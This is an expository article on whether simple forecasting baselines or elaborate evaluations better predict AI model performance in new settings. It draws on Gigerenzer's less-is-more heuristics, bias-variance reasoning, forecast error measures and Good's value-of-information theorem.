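# Simple baselines and detailed evaluations as predictors of AI model behaviour in new settings

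## What is being predicted, and how predictions are compared

Researchers forecast how an AI model will perform in settings where nobody has tested it by using what they already know about the model, usually its results on some tests. Most of these tests are benchmarks. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset, a rule for scoring the answers, and a public ranking of models by score. A language model benchmark is usually a long list of questions, with the results reported as a single percentage.

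Suppose a new model has answered 50 of the 5,000 questions in a benchmark and got 36 right. Someone has to predict how it will do on the other 4,950, how it will do on a different benchmark, and how it will behave in public use. Running every test takes a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites 4,200 hours of processor time for putting a single large model through one collection of benchmarks. For public use, there is no complete list of questions to run.

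The simplest prediction is 36 out of 50, or 72 per cent. If the 50 questions were drawn at random, the typical error is about 6 points, so the true score could easily be 66 or 78. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. A forecaster could try to improve on this estimate by fitting a formula to the results of older models.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that rules which ignore most of the available information can predict better than complex models when data are scarce and the future is uncertain. It is an open question how far this applies to forecasts about AI, and so whether the extra work of an elaborate evaluation improves them. A reference predictor, or simple baseline, is a simple forecasting rule that someone fixes in advance and compares with a more elaborate forecast. An elaborate evaluation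 uses many tests, fitted parameters or detailed task annotations to describe or predict what a model can do. Comparing the two matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) defines the frontier by date, so a model is on it if no earlier model has a higher score.

### From the last score to a capability profile

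The simplest forecast for the new model is the last observed value. If the developer's previous model scored 70 per cent on the benchmark, the forecast is 70 per cent, and it can be made without running the new model. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* lists this rule, called the naïve method, and the plain average of past values as baselines for judging other methods. The naïve method can be very hard to beat. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which every change is pure chance, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that any complex method that appears to do better on such a series does so by chance.

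The sample average, 72, at least uses the new model's own answers.

A general capability score is one number per model that summarises its results on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues try two versions. One is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' responses they prefer. They fit a two-parameter S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score from either number.

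Regression on many scores uses a model's results on individual questions instead of a single summary score. It is fitted to source models, whose results on every question are available, and makes forecasts for target models, which have answered only a few questions, here 50. The regression finds a weight for each of the 50 questions so that the weighted sum of a source model's results comes close to its full score. Applying the same weights to a target model's 50 results gives the forecast of its full score. A question that separates good models from bad ones gets a large weight, and one that every model gets right doesn't help the forecast.

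The most elaborate option is an annotated capability profile, which is a set of separate ability estimates for one model, matched to the demands of a task. Someone has to rate each question for demands such as specialist knowledge and the number of reasoning steps, and the forecast can then differ from one question to the next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the gain with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends entirely on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a formula with a single feature predicts either quite well. Two more systems need a formula with both features. Simple formulas fail for the last two, and a richer profile built on the same two features would help very little.

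"Simple" can mean few inputs, few fitted parameters or little computation, and a method can be simple in one sense but not another. The sample average has fifty inputs and no fitted parameters. A capability score enters the final formula as one input with two parameters, but producing it may have required a great many tests. Zhang and colleagues use the name "simple baseline" for a method that repeats the regression above 10,000 times on different random sets of questions and keeps the best run. The idea is simple and the method requires little from the target model, but it takes a lot of computation. A claim that simple rules win or lose therefore means little unless it specifies the sense of "simple".

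### Five prediction tasks

All of these methods learn from some cases and make forecasts about others. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a predictor was built on and the cases it is applied to. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score carries over to new questions when the model is independent of the test data (it did not train on the questions, for instance), the questions are independent draws from one fixed pool, and there are enough of them. The forecast of 72 per cent depends on these conditions, so it applies only to questions from the same pool. Even a careful copy of a benchmark can draw from a different pool. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the copy, although their ranking held.

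Shifts of five kinds matter for AI models, and each makes a separate prediction task.

1. A stronger model on a known benchmark. The questions stay the same and the model changes. Forecasting for models that resemble the source models is interpolation; forecasting for models outside their range, such as better ones, is extrapolation. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests extrapolation by drawing source models from the weakest 50 or 70 per cent and making forecasts only for the top 30 per cent.
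2. A known model on a benchmark it has not taken. Here the forecaster has scores from other benchmarks and not one answer from this one. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this as a separate line of research from estimating a full score out of a few questions, and calls it score completion, since the job is to fill the gaps in a table of models and benchmarks.
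3. Unfamiliar questions. The forecast concerns a single question or task, of a kind missing from the data behind the predictor, and takes the form of a probability that the model will succeed.
4. A model not yet released. There are no answers to go on, perhaps only a release date or a planned amount of computing power.
5. Behaviour in deployment. Users choose the questions, conversations run on, the model may have access to tools, and the outcome of interest may be its conduct and have nothing to do with right answers.

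Real forecasts often combine several of these tasks. A company that wants to know how next year's model will behave with customers has to predict how a stronger, unreleased model will handle unfamiliar requests in deployment. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the testing theorist Michael Kane, who likened the steps from a score to a conclusion to the spans of a bridge. One failed step can be enough to undermine the conclusion, however solid the others are. Good results on one of the five tasks are therefore weak evidence about the rest.

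### Testing a predictor on cases it has not seen

A formula can match past data closely and still forecast badly. The chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from the same textbook, says that a method's accuracy can be judged only on new data that played no part in fitting it. A formula overfits when it reproduces accidents of its sample that will not recur. The regression on 50 questions is at clear risk of this. Zhang and colleagues collected results for at least 84 models per benchmark and used three quarters of them as source models in their interpolation tests, which in the smallest case leaves 63 models for fitting 50 weights. With no restraint on the weights, the regression might fit those models to within 1 point but have a prediction error of 6 points on new ones.

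Cross-validation is an easy way to estimate a formula's error on models that were not used to fit it. A researcher with 60 models splits them at random into five groups of 12, fits the formula on 48 models, forecasts the remaining 12, and repeats this for each group. Because the random split mixes old models with new and weak ones with strong, the result measures how well the formula interpolates. The estimated error can be too low if the next model is better than all 60.

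A backtest checks a forecasting method against past outcomes, using only data that was available before each one. Pimpale and colleagues ordered 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of roughly equal size. They then forecast each later group using curves fitted to all the groups before it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) backtests AI agents that forecast world events, using 287 questions set at past dates and limiting searches to material published by then.

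Backtests can easily leak information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. A capability score that draws on all 38 models contains information from the newest ones, and if it includes the benchmark it is supposed to forecast, it contains part of the answer. When Pimpale and colleagues test the principal component, they guard against both problems by leaving out the target benchmark and recomputing the score from the data available at each point. A subtler leak occurs when a researcher tries several methods, sees which one would have worked, and presents it as the natural choice. Fixing a reference predictor in advance guards against this. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles, also asks forecasters to settle their criteria beforehand, and observes that even academic studies often violate such principles. No arrangement of past data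 helps with a sudden break that has not happened yet. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that even a time-ordered test will then grossly underestimate future error.

### Measuring the error

Suppose an elaborate method forecasts the scores of five target models and misses by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 points, while the reference predictor misses each score by 5. Mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, regardless of direction, which is 4 points for the elaborate method (20 divided by 5). Median absolute error is the middle miss when the misses are sorted by size, which is 2 points. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses extra weight. The elaborate method's squared misses add up to 162 and average 32.4, so its root mean squared error is about 5.7 points.

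The skill score puts the two methods on one scale by measuring the share of the reference predictor's error that each removes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the reference predictor's error. A perfect forecast scores 1, one with the same error as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | Root mean squared error |
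|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate method (misses of 1, 2, 2, 3, 12) | 4 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Reference predictor (misses of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Skill score of the elaborate method | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.14 |

Depending on the column, the same ten forecasts make the elaborate method look excellent, slightly useful or worse than nothing. The right column to use depends on how much a 12-point miss matters and where it falls, since a large miss on the strongest of the five models may matter more than four good forecasts for the others. Research on AI models has not settled on one measure, so a 4-point error in one paper is often not comparable to a 4-point error in another. Zhang and colleagues report mean absolute error, which they call the estimation gap. Pimpale and colleagues report root mean squared error, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports median error. *Efficient Benchmarking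 Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* reports both mean absolute error and root mean squared error, along with two measures of ranking. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* advises against using mean squared error.

The skill score comes from weather forecasting. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of forecast researchers, gives an invented year of rain forecasts that were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83 per cent. It rained on only 105 days, so a forecaster who said "no rain" every day would have been right 71 per cent of the time. The forecasts were wrong on 61 days and "no rain" would have been wrong on 105, so the skill score, with wrong days as the error, is 1 − 61/105, or 0.42.

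A weak reference makes any method look skilful. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naïve method available. The usual candidates are the long-term average for the place and season, and persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today. The paper adds that a weighted combination of the two beats either one alone, a decades-old result that had little effect on practice. Researchers forecasting AI behaviour may be able to build a stronger reference in the same way, by combining the sample average with the previous model's score, both of which take almost no effort to obtain.

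People who argue about baselines tend to confuse the question of how accurate simple predictors are with the question of whether they belong next to evaluations even where they are less accurate. JWGFVR draws a similar distinction between the quality of a forecast, which is how well it matches events, and its value, which is how much it helps someone decide. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns scores badly, but may still be what an official needs to issue a warning. Similarly, a sample average of 72 may be less accurate than a fitted forecast of 85 and still be useful, because the 13-point gap is a reason to check the formula before relying on it. An elaborate evaluation that forecasts no better than the average can also be worth running if it shows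 which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

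## The case that ignoring information improves prediction

Gigerenzer argues that a simple forecast can be more accurate than a complex one, so even a forecaster with unlimited time and data should sometimes prefer it. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of rules of thumb, which is that they save time, data or computation but lose some accuracy. On that view, a forecaster settles for a sample average only when there aren't the resources for a proper evaluation. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where using more information or computation makes predictions less accurate, even when neither is scarce. They mean that there is typically a point beyond which more information does harm, not that less is always better.

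Gigerenzer and Brighton took random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000 and fitted curves to them. Curves with more bends fitted the sampled days more closely, but the best predictor for other days was a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, which has at most three bends. Simpler curves missed part of the seasonal pattern, and more flexible ones overfitted.

A heuristic is an explicit decision rule that deliberately leaves out information. It may ignore some cues, which are the pieces of information used to make a prediction. It may also use all the cues but ignore how much each should count, or ignore how the cues depend on one another. The term "heuristic" has had negative connotations in psychology since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used it to explain errors in human reasoning. Leaving out information also goes against a respected tradition.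 The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended using all the available evidence when estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good argued that it is irrational to leave recorded observations unused. Gigerenzer and his colleagues respond mostly with contests, in which they write a heuristic as a computer program and test how well it predicts.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, decides which of two things ranks higher on some measure. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) explains it with a quiz question: which city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne? Someone who doesn't know the answer may still know cues, which are facts that go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in Germany's top division. A cue's validity is the proportion of its answers that are right, counting only the cases where it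 gives one. In pairs of large German cities where only one has a team, that city is the larger one 87 per cent of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87.

Take-the-best has a search rule (go through the cues in order of validity), a stopping rule (stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ) and a decision rule (choose the city with the "yes"). These are the nine cues in the study, with their values for the two cities:

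| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-division football team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
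| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

Hamburg and Cologne are the same on the top four cues. Only Hamburg is a state capital, so take-the-best stops there and correctly picks Hamburg (1.65 million people against 0.95 million). The licence plate cue favours Cologne, but it is further down the list, so it isn't used. Because later cues can't change the answer, some mistakes are unavoidable. For Essen and Dortmund, the first cue that differs is the football team. Only Dortmund has one, so take-the-best picks Dortmund, although Essen had about 28,000 more people.

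Tallying uses all the cues but ignores their validity. It counts the yeses for each city and chooses the city with more. Hamburg and Cologne have five each, so the choice between them is a guess.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who studied how well regression formulas predict without their estimated weights. In the 1970s, Dawes and other researchers found that formulas with equal or even random weights predicted almost as well as multiple regression, and sometimes better. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* recounts that Dawes called such formulas improper linear models in a 1979 paper and showed that they could also beat the judgement of clinicians. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished listeners at conferences told him that his results were impossible.

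Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran take-the-best, tallying, regression and three other methods on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated quiz-takers who recognised different numbers of cities. When these quiz-takers knew every fact about the cities they recognised, take-the-best and tallying both averaged 69.1 per cent correct and regression averaged 69.4. Across all levels of knowledge, take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values per question.

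The simpler method matched the regression's accuracy with less effort, which is consistent with the bargain view. The comparison also did not test prediction, because the quiz used the same cities that the regression was fitted to.

### Twenty data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested prediction directly in a 1999 study. They collected 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Ten came from a textbook on applied regression, so the selection was unlikely to favour heuristics. Every task was a choice between two items, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, based on cues such as writing scores. They cross-validated all the methods, which corrected an unfairness in Dawes's original demonstrations, where regression was tested on new data but equal weights were not.

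Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, plot the average accuracy of three methods, with all results between 68 and 78 per cent correct. Regression was best at fitting data it had already seen, but on new data take-the-best came first, tallying second and regression last. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

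The methods differ by only a few percentage points on new data, but take-the-best's win over regression surprised people who knew the field. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result in advance, nobody picked take-the-best to win, and experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

Plain regression may be a weak test of take-the-best. In 2003, Nick Chater and three colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with a three-layer neural network, a decision-tree program called C4.5, and two exemplar models, which judge a new case by its resemblance to stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods had at most 40 per cent of the cities to learn from. The complex methods did better when they had more.

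In 2006, Brighton reanalysed that second result and found that Chater's team had tested each method on the whole set of cities, including the ones it had learned from. As the learning sample grows, this kind of test increasingly favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison with cross-validation, take-the-best predicted more accurately at every sample size than a simple one-layer network (in effect a logistic regression), a nearest-neighbour model, and the tree programs C4.5 and CART. Gigerenzer and Brighton's plot of these results doesn't include the three-layer network, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the others.

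Brighton and Gigerenzer report the same comparison for house prices, the number of species on Galápagos islands and mammal lifespans. Take-the-best wins for most sample sizes, though not necessarily all. They add that take-the-best, like any method, is bound to do badly in some environments and against some competitors.

The main limit of these contests for forecasting AI models is that they test comparisons between two items. Take-the-best picks the larger item but doesn't estimate the difference. It could help decide which of two models will do better in a new setting, but a forecast of 72 per cent requires a rule that produces a number.

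### Bias, variance and a worked case

The contests show that simple rules can win, and statistics offers a reason. If a forecaster could repeat the same exercise many times, each time with a fresh sample of data, the average squared error would split into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average forecast across those samples. Variance is how much the forecast changes from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method tends to have low bias, because it can fit almost any pattern, and high variance, because it overfits easily. A rigid rule tends to have high bias and low variance.

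Suppose the new AI model from the opening example would score 75 per cent on the full set of 5,000 questions, though nobody knows this yet, and the developer's previous model scored 70. One forecaster uses the new model's average on a random sample of 50 questions. Over many samples this forecast averages 75, so it has no bias, but its variance is 75 × 25 / 50, or 37.5 squared points. Another forecaster ignores the new model's answers and predicts 70. That forecast is always 5 points too low, so its squared bias is 25, but it has no variance because it doesn't depend on the sample. There is no noise, since the score on a fixed set of questions is a fixed number.

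| Questions answered | Expected squared error of the sample average | Expected squared error of the previous score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | 9.4 | 25 |

Up to 75 questions, the forecaster who ignores every answer does better. Beyond that, the sample average is more accurate, and the gap keeps growing because the other forecast's bias never shrinks. The turning point also depends on the size of that bias. If the previous model had scored only 60, the squared bias would be 225, and nine questions would be enough for the sample average to do better. A forecaster who doesn't know the true score can't calculate the turning point in advance, so choosing the simple rule means assuming its bias is small.

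Combining the two forecasts is a compromise. With 50 questions, a plain average halves the bias and cuts the variance to a quarter, for a total error of about 15.6, well below that of either forecast alone. Regularised and Bayesian models build on the same idea, and they are the strongest reason to think that heuristics are not the only way to reduce variance.

In the temperature example, Gigerenzer and Brighton then invent a town where the true seasonal pattern is a degree-3 curve. A degree-2 curve is biased because it can't match this pattern however much data there is, while a degree-10 curve can match it and has no bias. With samples of 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve still predicts better because its lower variance more than makes up for its bias.

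The same reasoning explains the success of take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton compare the heuristic with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. Ordinary take-the-best measures the validity of each cue on its own. The greedy version measures it on the pairs that earlier cues have failed to separate, which takes account of overlap between cues. For example, if exposition sites and football teams are mostly in the same cities, a football team is less informative once the exposition cue has been used. But each new estimate rests on fewer pairs, so it varies more from sample to sample, and in the contest on German cities the greedy ordering lowered take-the-best's accuracy to the level of its complex rivals.

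To find the source of the difference, they ran both versions in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. Take-the-best predicted better where all the cues were strongly related to the outcome and differed mainly in how often they separated two items. It predicted worse where the cues were unrelated to one another and each outweighed all the later ones together. In both environments, almost all of the gap came from variance rather than bias. Take-the-best even had zero bias in the second environment, because its structure matched the true pattern perfectly, but it was still the worse predictor. So whether a heuristic will predict well depends not only on how well it suits the structure of the problem, but also on the amount of data and the method it is compared with.

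### When not knowing is itself a cue

Some less-is-more effects don't depend on noisy estimates. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. That half could use the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognises only one of two things infers that it ranks higher. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the mechanism.

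The heuristic works because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so the names a person knows tend to belong to large cities. It is useless where recognition is unrelated to the measure in question, and it can't help someone who recognises every option.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer work out how many questions a person should get right. There are N cities, of which the person recognises n, and the quiz covers every possible pair. The recognition validity, α, is the chance of being right when the person recognises one city and simply chooses it. The knowledge validity, β, is the chance of being right when the person recognises both and has to use other knowledge. With neither city recognised, the person guesses. The expected proportion of correct answers is

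f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · (N − n)/(N − 1) · α + (N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · ½ + (n/N) · (n − 1)/(N − 1) · β

Each of the three terms is the share of one kind of pair multiplied by the chance of getting that kind right. In the example, three sisters face a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them, the middle one has heard of 50 and the eldest has heard of all 100. Recognition validity is 0.8 and knowledge validity is 0.6.

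The test has 4,950 pairs. In 2,500 of them, the middle sister knows one city but not the other, and she gets 80 per cent right, or 2,000. In another 1,225 she knows neither city, and guessing gives her 612.5 correct answers on average. In the last 1,225 she knows both and gets 60 per cent right, or 735. Her total is 3,347.5 correct answers, a score of about 0.68. The eldest sister, who can never use the recognition heuristic, scores 0.60, and the youngest, who always guesses, scores 0.50. Under the formula, accuracy peaks when 60 cities are known, at only slightly above the middle sister's score. As long as the two validities stay constant, a less-is-more effect occurs whenever recognition validity is higher than knowledge validity.

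In real life the validities change as a person learns, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a learner who picks up German city names in the order of their fame among 67 Chicago students. They still found the effect: a learner who knew all 83 cities and two useful facts about each did worse than one who had learned only 23 cities. With nine facts about each city, the effect almost disappeared.

People seem to use the heuristic. When 22 students judged pairs of German cities and recognised only one of the two, they chose it 90 per cent of the time.

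The eldest sister lost a good cue when she learned the last 50 names. If she had made a list a year earlier of the cities she had heard of, she could have used it to score at least as well as the middle sister. A forecaster with a database can always keep such a list. This version of less-is-more is therefore a weaker reason to keep forecasts about AI models simple than the variance argument, which applies even to a forecaster who never forgets anything.

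### Where simple rules should win

Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the environment where it is used. They treat this fit as a research question, asking in which environments a given rule beats its rivals. For tallying, they cite early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who found that equal weights succeed under three conditions.

- The outcome is only weakly predictable. Einhorn and Hogarth put the limit at an R² of 0.5, which means that the best linear formula explains no more than half of the variation.
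- There are few cases per cue, at most ten.
- The cues are correlated with one another.

The reasons follow from the formula for error. Noisy outcomes and small samples both make estimated weights unreliable. If two cues carry much the same information, it is hard to estimate how to divide the weight between them, but the division makes little difference to the forecast. Redundant cues also favour take-the-best, because the cues it never reaches would mostly repeat the information in the deciding cue.

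Forecasts of benchmark scores can easily meet the condition on sample size. The regression described earlier has 50 weights and as few as 63 source models, or about 1.3 cases per cue. Its cues are probably correlated too, because a strong model does better than a weak one on most kinds of question. But that pattern may also make scores easy to predict, in which case the condition on weak predictability fails, so the theory alone isn't enough to tell which method should predict better.

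Gigerenzer's case also draws on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921 (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015, *Heuristics*). Under risk, all the options and consequences are known, and their probabilities are known or can be reliably estimated. Roulette is an example, and so is predicting the score on 5,000 fixed questions from a random sample of them. Under uncertainty, some of the options, consequences or probabilities are unknown. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought that even planning a picnic fell outside his theory, because something unexpected might happen. Predicting how the public will use next year's AI model seems closer to uncertainty than to risk.

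Neth and Gigerenzer recommend probability theory and statistics for risk and heuristics for uncertainty. They cite the risk models of large banks as evidence that calculation fails under uncertainty, because they say these models neither predicted nor prevented any financial crisis.

This argument needs different evidence from the one about variance. The formula for error and cross-validation with random splits both assume that the sample and the new cases come from the same source. The contest on 20 data sets used such splits, so it tested prediction under conditions close to risk. It supports the claim about small samples but provides very little evidence about a changing world. Testing that part of the argument requires forecasts in time order, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues rely mainly on two cases.

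### Portfolios and flu

An investor has to decide how to divide money among N funds. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for the mathematically optimal answer, the mean-variance portfolio, which gives the highest expected return for a chosen level of risk. It requires estimating the average return and variability of every fund, and how each pair of funds moves together. That makes 65 estimates for 10 funds and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule, which Markowitz used for his own retirement savings, puts an equal share into each fund and requires no estimates.

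Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems. Each model used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month. The ten-year window then moved forward a month, and the process repeated until the data ran out. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of the 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one), second on turnover (how much trading a strategy requires) and fifth on the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk).

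Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that no optimising model could consistently earn better returns than 1/N. That is fair, but 1/N came fifth on a standard measure, behind four models. The result supports using 1/N as a baseline that is hard for elaborate strategies to beat, but it doesn't show that 1/N is the best strategy by every standard.

Neth and Gigerenzer explain the result through bias and variance. Equal shares are probably wrong for any particular set of funds, so their bias is high. Their variance is zero because they don't change with the data. Neth and Gigerenzer accept that Markowitz's model would do better if investors had a large amount of relevant data and markets were stable. But they argue that markets keep changing, so only a small part of even a long record may still be relevant, and the sample then seems larger than it is.

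The flu case involves a more elaborate model, Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from Google searches. According to lecture slides by Gigerenzer, Google started from about 50 million search terms, trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007 and used 45 variables in the first version. After it failed to predict the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Google increased the number of variables to 160.

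*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with the naïve method, which it calls the recency heuristic. This method takes the most recent week's proportion of flu-related doctor visits as its forecast for this week, and it was more accurate than Google's system. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, the comparison covered March 2007 to August 2015 and included three updates that Google made to the system. Google shut the system down in 2015.

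The strength of the recency heuristic is that it recovers quickly from errors. If flu suddenly rises from 2 per cent of doctor visits to 5, the forecast for that week is 3 points too low, but the next one starts from 5. A model trained on earlier winters can keep making the same mistake for as long as the outbreak follows an unfamiliar pattern. This is what we would expect from Gigerenzer's argument about uncertainty, and the natural response of adding more variables failed.

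Still, this comparison covers only one series and one complex model, and the series suits the recency heuristic because flu usually changes gradually from week to week. The heuristic can never predict an outbreak before it starts. A modeller could combine last week's figure with the time of year, which also affects flu, and that model would be harder to beat than Google's.

Katsikopoulos and his co-authors have since added a second simple rule, the trend-recency heuristic, in their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. It predicts that the next change will equal the last one. After a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, it forecasts 4 per cent, while the plain recency heuristic forecasts 3. When a series keeps climbing, as the best score on a new AI benchmark often does, repeating the last value gives a forecast that is too low every time, while repeating the last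 change can keep up until the climb slows.

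## The case that richer models win when they are fitted well

Gigerenzer's opponents hold that a forecaster never needs to discard information. They argue that if extra data makes a forecast worse, the forecaster has weighted the data wrongly, and a better-fitted model's forecast would have improved with it. They can cite a theorem about free information, and weaknesses in the regression that take-the-best and tallying outperformed.

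### Why free information should not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone considering a bet on the racehorse Eclipse. They can work out its chance of winning from only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Each answer is right relative to its own evidence. Carnap's principle of total evidence favours the second, but Ayer asked what justifies that principle.

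I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published her version in 1931.

Good's reasoner always picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable. Releasing the model gains 10 if it is reliable and loses 20 if it isn't, and holding it back is worth 0. The expected utility of release is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the company holds the model back.

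Now someone offers a free test that 90 per cent of reliable models pass and 20 per cent of unreliable ones pass. The chance that the model is reliable and passes is 0.54, and the chance that it is unreliable and passes is 0.08. Releasing after a pass contributes 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.8. Releasing after a fail would contribute −5.8, so the company would hold the model back and get 0. The test raises the expected value of the decision from 0 to 3.8.

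To generalise, let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility when the test gives result k. Good's proof rests on the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The reasoner picks the best act for each result on the left side, and one act for all results on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because a reasoner who can vary the act can still choose the same one every time. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the test shows. Good extended the argument to data already on file by treating a look at the record as another free observation. This version matters to a forecaster who has a model's 50 answers and a table of older models' results.

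The theorem assumes that collecting and using the information takes no resources, and that looking at it does not change the facts that determine the payoffs. It also assumes that the reasoner keeps the same preferences, updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, and is certain to choose the best act afterwards.

The expected gain is also calculated from the reasoner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If unreliable models actually pass the test 80 per cent of the time, releasing after a pass contributes 0.54 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = −1, and the company would have done better without the test. In one argument, Hosiasson avoided this problem by assuming that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events occur. She showed that, under this assumption, a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much as one with less.

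Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* collects cases, some of them games, where free information hurts even an ideal reasoner. In one game, two players each get a payoff of 2 when neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns the state and the other knows that this has happened, the other changes strategy and the informed player gets at most 1.5.

Another case involves a single person, who can say only that Germany's chance of winning the next football World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. The person can bet €1 that a fair coin will match Germany's result, with heads for a win and tails for a failure, or pay 50 cents to avoid the bet. The chance of a match is exactly one half, whatever Germany's chance is, so the bet's expected value is zero, which is better than paying. But after the coin lands heads, a match means a German win, and its chance could be anything from 0.1 to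 0.9. Tails has the same effect. Someone who judges options by their worst case now sees an expected loss of 80 cents and pays the 50 cents, so by their own standards they would have been better off not seeing the coin.

The result depends on that cautious rule, but the rule is reasonable for people who can't assign a single probability to an outcome, a situation Gigerenzer calls uncertainty.

### Regression with a penalty

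Unlike the Bayesian reasoner Good describes, ordinary regression has no prior, meaning probabilities held before seeing the data. It uses the weights that best fit the sample, however small. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that this explains the less-is-more effects. On their account, extra information hurts only when a model gives it too much weight relative to prior knowledge, and ignoring it is never the best solution.

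Regularisation is a milder cure. It adds a penalty that keeps a model's parameters close to a simple default. In ridge regression the default is zero, and the method picks the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − prediction for case i)² + θ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum measures how badly the formula fits the sample. The second grows with the size of the weights, and θ sets how much it counts. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

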